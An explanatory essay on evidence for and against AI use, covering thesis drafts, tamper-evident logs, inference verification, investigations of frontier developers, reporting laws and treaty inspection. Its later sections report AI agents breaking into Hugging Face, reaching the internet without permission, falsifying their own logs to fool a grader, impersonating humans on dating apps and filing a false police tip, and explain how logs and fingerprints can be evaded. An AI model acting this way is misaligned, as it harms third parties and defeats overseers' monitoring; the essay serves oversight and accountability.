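Drafts are better evidence than a denial because they existed before the accusation. In a 2026 Dutch case, a marketing student whose thesis had AI-generated errors in its reference list admitted asking ChatGPT to reorganise the list, and produced an earlier version without the errors. The University of Groningen still found fraud, because three sources cited in the main text were missing from the list and it assumed that AI had invented them. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports that the judge searched for the three sources himself, found a matching publication for each, and cleared the student of fraud. The earlier list helped to show that the student had used AI late and in only one place, but it could not show who had written the text.

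Universities do not always look at such evidence. The OIA partly upheld a complaint from a student whose work Turnitin had flagged, because the university had not considered any notes, plans or earlier versions, although its rules said it would ask for them. In another Turnitin case, the university relied on an oral exam that tested the student's knowledge of the subject but did not let the student explain how they had done the work. The OIA upheld that complaint in full. In both cases it told the university to reconsider the accusation, so neither student had yet proved that they did not use AI.

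The most public test of drafts as proof was the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The detector Pangram rated one regional winner's story as 100% AI-written and another's as 88%, according to the news site Scroll, and readers accused a third winner, Jamir Nazir, because of his style. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, used no detector. Its director-general wrote in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) that the foundation had interviewed the winners about their creative process, examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and was satisfied that AI had not written any of the stories. Nazir went on to win the overall prize (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). The magazine *Granta* nevertheless stopped publishing the winners.

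Outsiders cannot assess those drafts, because the foundation described them only in general terms, and it had an interest in defending its judges' choices. Still, it looked at the right kind of material. A file's date on the writer's computer is easy to change, but an online editor such as Google Docs keeps the revision history on its servers. Someone could retype a chatbot's story into the editor, so an investigator should look for abandoned scenes and changes of plan that match the notes. Faking months of those would take far more work than faking a final draft.

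Handing over such records intrudes on the privacy of innocent people. According to Dataconomy, students whom a university accused on the basis of Turnitin reports felt pressured to hand over their search histories. One said that when the alternative is repeating a unit, "you just do what they want". A neutral examiner would reduce the intrusion by looking only at records from the days the student wrote the essay.

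### Could people have done the work?

An organisation that makes thousands of decisions can try to show that its staff had enough time to make them, reversing the argument critics made against Cigna. Suppose a benefits agency issued 2,400 decisions in a month and its 12 caseworkers each spent 120 hours on files. That is 1,440 hours, or 36 minutes per decision. If a careful decision takes about 25 minutes, the staff had enough time to make them all.

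This answers the charge that people *could not* have done the work, but an agency can have enough staff and use AI as well.

Records of work on the particular file are much stronger evidence. The agency might show that a caseworker opened the medical report at 10:04, saved three versions of the letter and sent it at 10:41, with notes that mention details from the report. The caseworker could still have used a chatbot in another window, but someone using one to save time would be less likely to leave that trail. The records must predate the complaint, because notes the caseworker wrote afterwards are little better than a denial.

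### Inspecting the systems

An independent expert can check directly for AI use by examining installed software, network traffic and accounts. But finding nothing is weak evidence if the expert does not know what to look for, as happened at first in the Pegasus case, or cannot see personal AI accounts, as at Dartmouth. An inspection in June can show little about what ran in January unless something recorded it at the time.

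A log that nobody can secretly alter seems to solve this last problem. One way to build it is with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short code. Changing a single character changes the code, and nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same code. Each new entry's code also depends on the code before it:

code of entry *n* = hash(entry *n* + code of entry *n* − 1)

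If somebody edits entry 212, its code and every code after it change. The owner could recalculate the whole chain to hide the edit, so an outsider has to hold a copy of the latest code from before the edit. An auditor can use that copy to prove that nobody has changed, removed or inserted an entry since.

The auditor cannot prove that the owner entered every event in the log. Suppose an insurer uses a program called Sorter to read the forms for all 1,000 claims it handles in a month, and the log correctly records 1,000 runs. On a rented server, the insurer also runs Scorer, an AI system that keeps no log and recommends refusing 400 of the claims.

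The auditor checks all 1,000 entries and finds the chain intact. Counting the entries doesn't reveal an omission either, because every claim has an entry. When a patient asks about claim 212, the log records only that Sorter read her form. This is excellent evidence of what Sorter did, but an insurer that had never owned Scorer would have exactly the same log, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the log provides no evidence about Scorer.

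### Proving that the declared model ran

Hardware attestation makes the log harder to evade on a particular machine. The processor has a secret key from its manufacturer. When software loads, the processor calculates the software's hash and signs it with the key, so an outsider can check which program is running. If that program cannot produce an answer without writing a log entry, the operator can't use it on that machine without leaving a record. The slowdown can be small, as Cai and colleagues found in their trial of secure hardware.

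A checker can also recompute a sample of the outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible token, then the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise, so a checker with the same model, prompt, settings and seed should get the same token.

In practice, rounding differs slightly between machines and workloads. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even with no random noise. Their method therefore measures how badly the provider's token loses on the checker's machine:

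gap = total for the checker's token − total for the provider's token

The gap is zero when the tokens match, which happened more than 98% of the time in the tests. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

With 300 tokens, the method gave a randomly chosen batch from a model compressed to 4-bit precision a larger score than a randomly chosen batch from the original model more than 99.9% of the time. A slight change in the amount of randomness was harder to detect for one model when the checker and provider used different chips. The checker can reduce false alarms by raising the score threshold, but will then miss more cheating.

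This check adds no overhead for the provider. The checker can process a finished text in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. Rechecking 1% of the outputs would therefore take roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of the original computing time. But the checker needs a copy of the model. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, could remove that need, but it is far too slow. For a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, Karvonen and colleagues report estimates of about 23 days to prepare the cryptographic commitments and 18 days to produce the proof.

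An alternative that takes less computation is to check a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. However, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a match shows only that the text is consistent with the model, not that the model wrote it. An insurer could have Scorer write a refusal letter, run the letter through an approved model and submit the resulting fingerprint, which would match.

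A provider can also serve customers from one model and answer the auditor from another if the auditor asks for a fingerprint only after the service has answered. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes that providers commit to a record of the model's internal activity before they know what the auditor will ask to see. The commitment would use a Merkle tree, which condenses many records into one hash. This makes it harder to swap models in a session the provider has declared, but it creates no record of undeclared sessions.

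The insurer could therefore attest the machine that runs Sorter, let an auditor recompute every Sorter output, and still pass every test while running Scorer elsewhere. These methods are even less useful to an insurer that used no AI, because it has no model to attest and no output to recompute.

### Closing the gap

To rule out a second system, an auditor has to account for everything that could have run one. Hardware accounting can rule out a large hidden operation much more easily than a small one. Suppose the insurer owns eight AI chips, which supply 5,760 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and attested logs and maintenance records account for 5,700 of them. The remaining 60 chip-hours are only about 1% of the total, but if Scorer needs three seconds per claim, it could process all 400 refusals in 20 minutes.

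A list of chips also misses AI that runs on somebody else's hardware. Scorer's server is rented, and a caseworker needs only a phone to use a chatbot. For most deployers, suppliers' invoices and the records of banks and internet providers are more useful than the list, and the deployer cannot quietly edit those records. But a free chatbot on an employee's own phone might leave no trace in any of them.

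A court could not reasonably require a deployer to exclude that last possibility, since nobody could do so. The court could ask for dated work on the disputed file, an inspection of the systems staff normally use, and a signed declaration about the rest. The declaration should cover any software used on the file, because "We did not use AI" is too vague. According to his professor, Newby denied that AI had fabricated his essay but said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant with AI features.

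Penalties for lying make the declaration more informative. Suppose the judge starts with a 50% probability that the deployer used AI. If every deployer that did not use AI signs, and half of those that used it sign falsely, a signature lowers that probability to 33%. If heavier penalties and a real chance of exposure mean that only one in ten deployers that used AI would lie, a signature lowers it to 9%.

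The penalty should apply to lies and to declarations that nobody checked, but not to every mistake. A manager cannot know everything employees do on their phones, and if honest deployers became afraid to sign, a refusal to sign would no longer be much evidence of AI use.

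## Verifying claims about frontier AI developers

Even a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) may not know everything its models do. On 17 July 2026, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to find out whether a break-in there had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's models had carried out the break-in, but the company found evidence of this only three days later. If Hugging Face had asked on 17 July whether those models were responsible, OpenAI could have honestly but wrongly denied it.

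### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to a system of AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out long tasks. The company used an AI model of its own to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and work out their order, which credentials the intruder had touched and which activity was a decoy. It had good evidence that somebody had used AI, but it did not know which model had powered the agents, or even whether that model was a hosted one that somebody had tricked or an open-weight one, which anyone can download.

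Few victims would have had records as good as those behind the company's later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Investigators had retrieved the agents' logs from an outside computer the agents were using as a base, and matched them with Hugging Face's own logs.

The two companies made the connection by comparing records. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. OpenAI says in its technical report that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

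Shared credentials could have been a coincidence, because some Hugging Face users had accidentally published theirs online, where any intruder might find them. The server name pointed to OpenAI, but an outsider who had broken into OpenAI first could also explain it. Ruling out an outsider required OpenAI's records of what its agents were doing.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its models were responsible for the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and the other was a more capable model it had not released. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. The admission is strong evidence of who was responsible, because a company has little reason to accept blame for somebody else's break-in. It is weaker evidence on matters where OpenAI could give a more flattering account, such as how early it should have known.

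OpenAI's technical report is fairly candid that the company had evidence of its agents' unauthorized activity for weeks before it understood what the evidence meant. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server, but the leaders in charge of incidents did not learn how much the agents were communicating.

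### Six days at OpenAI

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI, including which models took part and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' messages in May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreement also did not cover whether such behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI had investigated it.

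The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI gave them a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and eventually about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and reasoned. At first they had only about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations of this selection, OpenAI added transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board.

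METR had two sets of records, the messages on the board and the agents' transcripts, so it could use one to test whether the other was complete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it. This is a better check than confirming that a single log is unaltered. But OpenAI supplied both sets, so the test would miss any agents that OpenAI had removed from both. METR noticed no sign of such removals.

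The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. OpenAI said it could not recover those timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were accurate enough to put the main events in order, but they would be weak evidence in a dispute that depended on a few seconds.

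In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also falsified its own record, making it show one command while a different one ran. The agents did this to fool a program they expected to grade their work. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI could therefore hand over a faithful copy of a log that its own model had altered, whereas courts usually worry that the deployer has altered it.

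There was far too much text for the investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, analyse most of it. METR found that the model made errors and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was describing. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have detected them.

METR concluded that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could not check this by querying the unreleased model, as a customer can with a model offered through an API, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

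Despite these limits, the investigators' visits corrected the outside account. Hugging Face had inferred that "the agent" was trying to steal the answers to its test. The investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that about 700 agents had taken part and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could state whether the cuts mattered. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond the cuts the report notes, which include details of how OpenAI had trained and used the unreleased model. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

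METR defends the arrangement as an "excellent precedent" and praises OpenAI for sharing more data than it first offered. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators influenced its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. A court-appointed expert would not have this concern, because they would not depend on developers for future invitations.

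Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under American computer crime law. A criminal investigation could examine the dates that OpenAI had excluded, but it would probably be slower, and a company facing charges has good reason not to volunteer information. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that OpenAI was under heavy pressure to explain itself. Its openness after a public break-in therefore does not show that it would be as open about an incident nobody else had noticed.

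### What Anthropic could see

A supplier may recognise its own model behind another company's product. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that advertised its dating apps as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude ran more than 4,700 invented profiles on the apps and talked to at least 25,000 people through them. The apps had about three AI profiles for every real, paid worker. A user who knew that ratio still could not tell whether a particular match was human, but the supplier could use its logs to identify which conversations Claude had conducted.

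Anthropic makes a more contentious accusation against Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese AI developers. It says both secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as those of their own models. It also says they saved exchanges with Claude to train those models, a practice called distillation.

Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) describes these as user inputs, but Anthropic presents them as the scale of each company's whole distillation effort. For customers' requests specifically, Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, but it gives no comparable figure for DeepSeek. It says DeepSeek picked out some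 customers who were using particular coding tools, so an outsider who tested DeepSeek's model without one of those tools could have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic claims "high confidence" in these attributions. It looks for irregular activity and metadata that reveal networks of accounts, then tries to trace each network to an organisation. In an earlier disclosure, in February, it said metadata had led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek. The content of requests can also help. For instance, Anthropic says one person uploaded surveillance data thinking they were using Kimi, Moonshot's model.

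Anthropic's logs are direct evidence that Claude answered the requests. The sender's identity is an inference, because the requests came through proxy services that used false names. Anthropic found that some accounts in one network it linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An unofficial reseller could have advertised Kimi and supplied Claude without Moonshot knowing. This would make little financial sense if Claude cost the reseller more than Kimi, but it could if the reseller was using stolen access.

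A neutral expert could test whether Moonshot forwards customer requests to Anthropic. Customers would send requests directly to Moonshot's service, each containing a random phrase that appears nowhere else, and the expert would search Anthropic's logs for those phrases. If Moonshot forwarded 5% of requests at random, sending 60 would give about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Finding none would not clear Moonshot, because it could have stopped forwarding requests after the accusation. To check earlier months, the expert could search the logs for conversations that customers had saved.

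*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reported that neither company had commented publicly by 22 September. China's Ministry of Commerce had rejected an earlier American accusation that Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, but its reply did not address the forwarding of customers' requests. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence for the earlier accusation, which was much less specific than the September one.

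The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, investigated the potential leaks. Stan adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies named by Anthropic, then focused on Moonshot and DeepSeek and questioned their staff. It had not decided on a penalty.

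The regulator may be able to get the companies' server records, which would show where they sent customers' requests. But opening an inquiry does not establish what the companies did, and Dellinger suggests that this one may have been a goodwill gesture before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The companies' silence is also weak evidence, because a company under investigation has reason to keep quiet whether or not it did anything wrong.

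Anthropic competes with both companies and benefits if customers distrust them, which is a good reason to have someone else check its logs. However, it made claims specific enough to disprove, and publishing them meant admitting that thousands of fraudulent accounts had used its service.

### When only the developer knows

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reports in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all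 its internal evaluations.

Hugging Face had a damaged network to investigate, but the Philadelphia police had only one message that looked like spam and no reason to ask an AI developer about it. If Anthropic had not found the incident in its own records, probably nobody would have known an AI was responsible.

The admission is good evidence of the incidents that Anthropic found but says little about how many it missed. An auditor could estimate that by searching the same records independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company finds 40 incidents and the auditor finds 20, of which 10 are also on the company's list. The company has then caught half of the auditor's incidents. If it caught half of all incidents, there were about

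40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80

in total. The true number is probably higher, because an incident that is hard for one searcher to spot is usually hard for the other. The method also fails if the developer never recorded the activity.

### If a developer denied running a model

OpenAI and Anthropic both volunteered what they had found. A developer could instead tell a regulator that its staff use nothing more capable than Model A, while its researchers secretly use a stronger Model B. Using a model inside the organisation that built it is called internal deployment, and in this case it would be undeclared.

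A sudden jump in the company's research output might be circumstantial evidence, but more staff or a better way of using Model A could also explain it. A regulator could give Model A one of the problems the company had solved and let it try 100 times. If it failed every time, Model A probably did not solve the problem alone, but a talented employee might have. As in *Aventis*, disproving one explanation does not prove the accuser's.

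Statistical tests would face a similar difficulty, because nobody outside the company can query Model B and there is no trusted copy to compare its output with. Signs of AI in the company's code would not prove that it used Model B, because the company admits to using Model A.

A disclosure order would be much more useful, if the regulator could get one. It should cover every model employees queried during a fixed period, including unnamed test versions, so that the company could not avoid it by arguing about what counts as a "model". If the company disobeyed a court's order, the court could treat the use of Model B as established. Without an order, the regulator would face the same Catch-22 as the patients in *Lokken*.

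The rules on spoliation would help only if the developer had a duty to keep the model or its logs. OpenAI handled this well after the Hugging Face attack by locking the unreleased model away instead of deleting it, so a court could still order a controlled test. A developer that deleted its model for safety reasons would also destroy evidence.

A presumption like the one for secret manufacturing processes could shift the burden of proof to the developer once a regulator had shown a substantial likelihood of undeclared use. A gap in the developer's computing records might help show that likelihood. Frontier developers also have less excuse than a small employer for lacking records, since they need to know how their expensive chips are being used. A cloud supplier's invoices could reveal unrecorded computing, but would seldom show which model was running.

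Insiders may be the best source of evidence. If 200 employees use a secret model and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 users, the chance is 18%. These figures assume that employees decide independently, but colleagues often share loyalties and fears. Still, a developer has to let many people use a secret model to benefit much from it, which makes a report more likely.

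### Duties to report and powers to inspect

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers some of developers' internal use of their models. Since January 2026, large developers have had to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

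The Philadelphia tip would hardly qualify as a critical safety incident. The definition mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill, so that exclusion might not cover the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a grading program, not the company.

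The deadline also depends on when a company "discovers" an incident. An on-call engineer at OpenAI saw part of the problem in June, and the company's leaders understood it in July. If only the leaders' knowledge counts as discovery, a developer that reads its logs late gets a later deadline.

SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A false denial about Model B could violate the Act if the model posed such a risk. But the Act gives the state no specific power to inspect the developer's systems, so proving the denial false would depend on whistleblowers, whom the Act protects, or on other investigative powers. A lawsuit can also provide access to the developer's records. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California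 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, so the deadline helps only once a developer has recognised the incident. The act also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

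The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress, would require reports of a short list of events, including a model hiding its actions from monitoring. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the duty would apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, but OpenAI could argue that it would not have had to report the attack, because the attack began in a structured test.

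The European Union has the strongest powers of the three. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. It can also evaluate the model through an API or its source code, and appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay.

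These powers work best on a model that the Commission knows about. The Act does not generally cover research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and its recitals exempt some purely internal uses. The developer of Model B would therefore argue that the Commission had no right to ask about it. The Commission would need to show that the model was already serving customers in some way, for example by doing work essential to a product on sale. To show that, it would need evidence of how the company used the model, which the inspection was supposed to supply.

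### Assessors inside the company

Voluntary arrangements now go further than some of these laws. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees' access. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

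An assessor who is on site every week is more likely to find Model B than one who arrives after an incident with seven agreed questions. Researchers may mention the model in a meeting, or its name may appear in shared code. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that Model B exists, and that assessors would find and report it 70% of the time if it did. If they report nothing, the probability falls to about 3%. But if their agreement excludes the team that runs the model, they would probably report nothing whether or not it exists, and the probability stays near 10%. Assessors should therefore publish which teams and systems they could not see.

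Comparing embedded assessors to bank examiners overstates the assessors' authority. American law gives bank examiners their access, and obstructing them can be a crime, whereas a developer agrees to its assessors' terms and can decline to renew them. Embedded assessors are still a large improvement on six days, and a legislature could make this existing practice a legal duty.

### Agreements between states

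Two governments that agreed to limit AI development would face the same problem with less trust and no court above them. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made an influential early proposal for checking large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) they held. The chips' owner would keep enough records of each training run to show how it had produced those weights. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

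Random sampling works well against a large violation. If a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden training run, inspectors who check 230 chips at random have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those. If the country instead runs a forbidden model that is already trained, using only 500 chips, inspectors need to check about 4,600 for the same chance. They would also have to recognise the forbidden use when they found it, and no sample of declared chips can include an undeclared one.

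Later proposals combine several methods so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches that cover both developing and running models. They include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues caution that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined attackers.

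Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues (2025) are somewhat more optimistic, concluding in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many agreements without speculative technical advances. The two positions are compatible, because a ban on enormous undeclared data centres is much easier to check than a rule about which model a few hundred researchers may use.

### When a refusal pleads security

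A developer or a state may refuse inspection because inspectors could steal model weights or learn military secrets. This concern is often genuine, as it is with trade secrets in a lawsuit, so a refusal alone is only weak evidence that the developer or state is hiding something else.

Inferring guilt from refusal can go badly wrong. Iraq repeatedly obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s, and many governments took this as a sign that it was hiding banned weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles. They concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to keep Iran unsure about whether he had any, which gave him a strong reason to seem guilty even without them.

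In 1993, North Korea refused to let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors into two sites, saying they were military. The agency already had samples that did not fit North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. The agency's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and reported that the agency could not verify that all the nuclear material was in peaceful use. The board did not need to find that North Korea had built a weapon to reach either conclusion.

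A treaty on AI could separate the two findings in the same way. A state that refused inspection would have broken its promise to allow it, and that alone could justify agreed consequences, such as suspending chip exports. To find that the state was running a forbidden model, the inspectors would need other evidence, such as unexplained electricity use or testimony from an engineer.

The treaty should also offer ways to inspect without exposing secrets. During a challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state cover sensitive equipment and restrict what inspectors see, but the state must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means. An inspector under an AI treaty might receive only a yes-or-no answer from a monitoring device that both sides had examined. A state that rejected even that would have a much weaker excuse, as would a litigant who refused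 confidential inspection in a lawsuit.

The same approach works for a company. A developer that refuses to give its model weights to a competitor's expert has done nothing suspicious. But if it already lets METR's staff work in its offices, and closes a single computing cluster to them when they ask what runs there, it has to explain why that cluster is different. If the reason is classified government work, a regulator could send an inspector with the necessary security clearance. If the developer also refuses that inspector, the refusal should count as evidence against its denial, but it would not prove that Model B exists without some other sign of the model.
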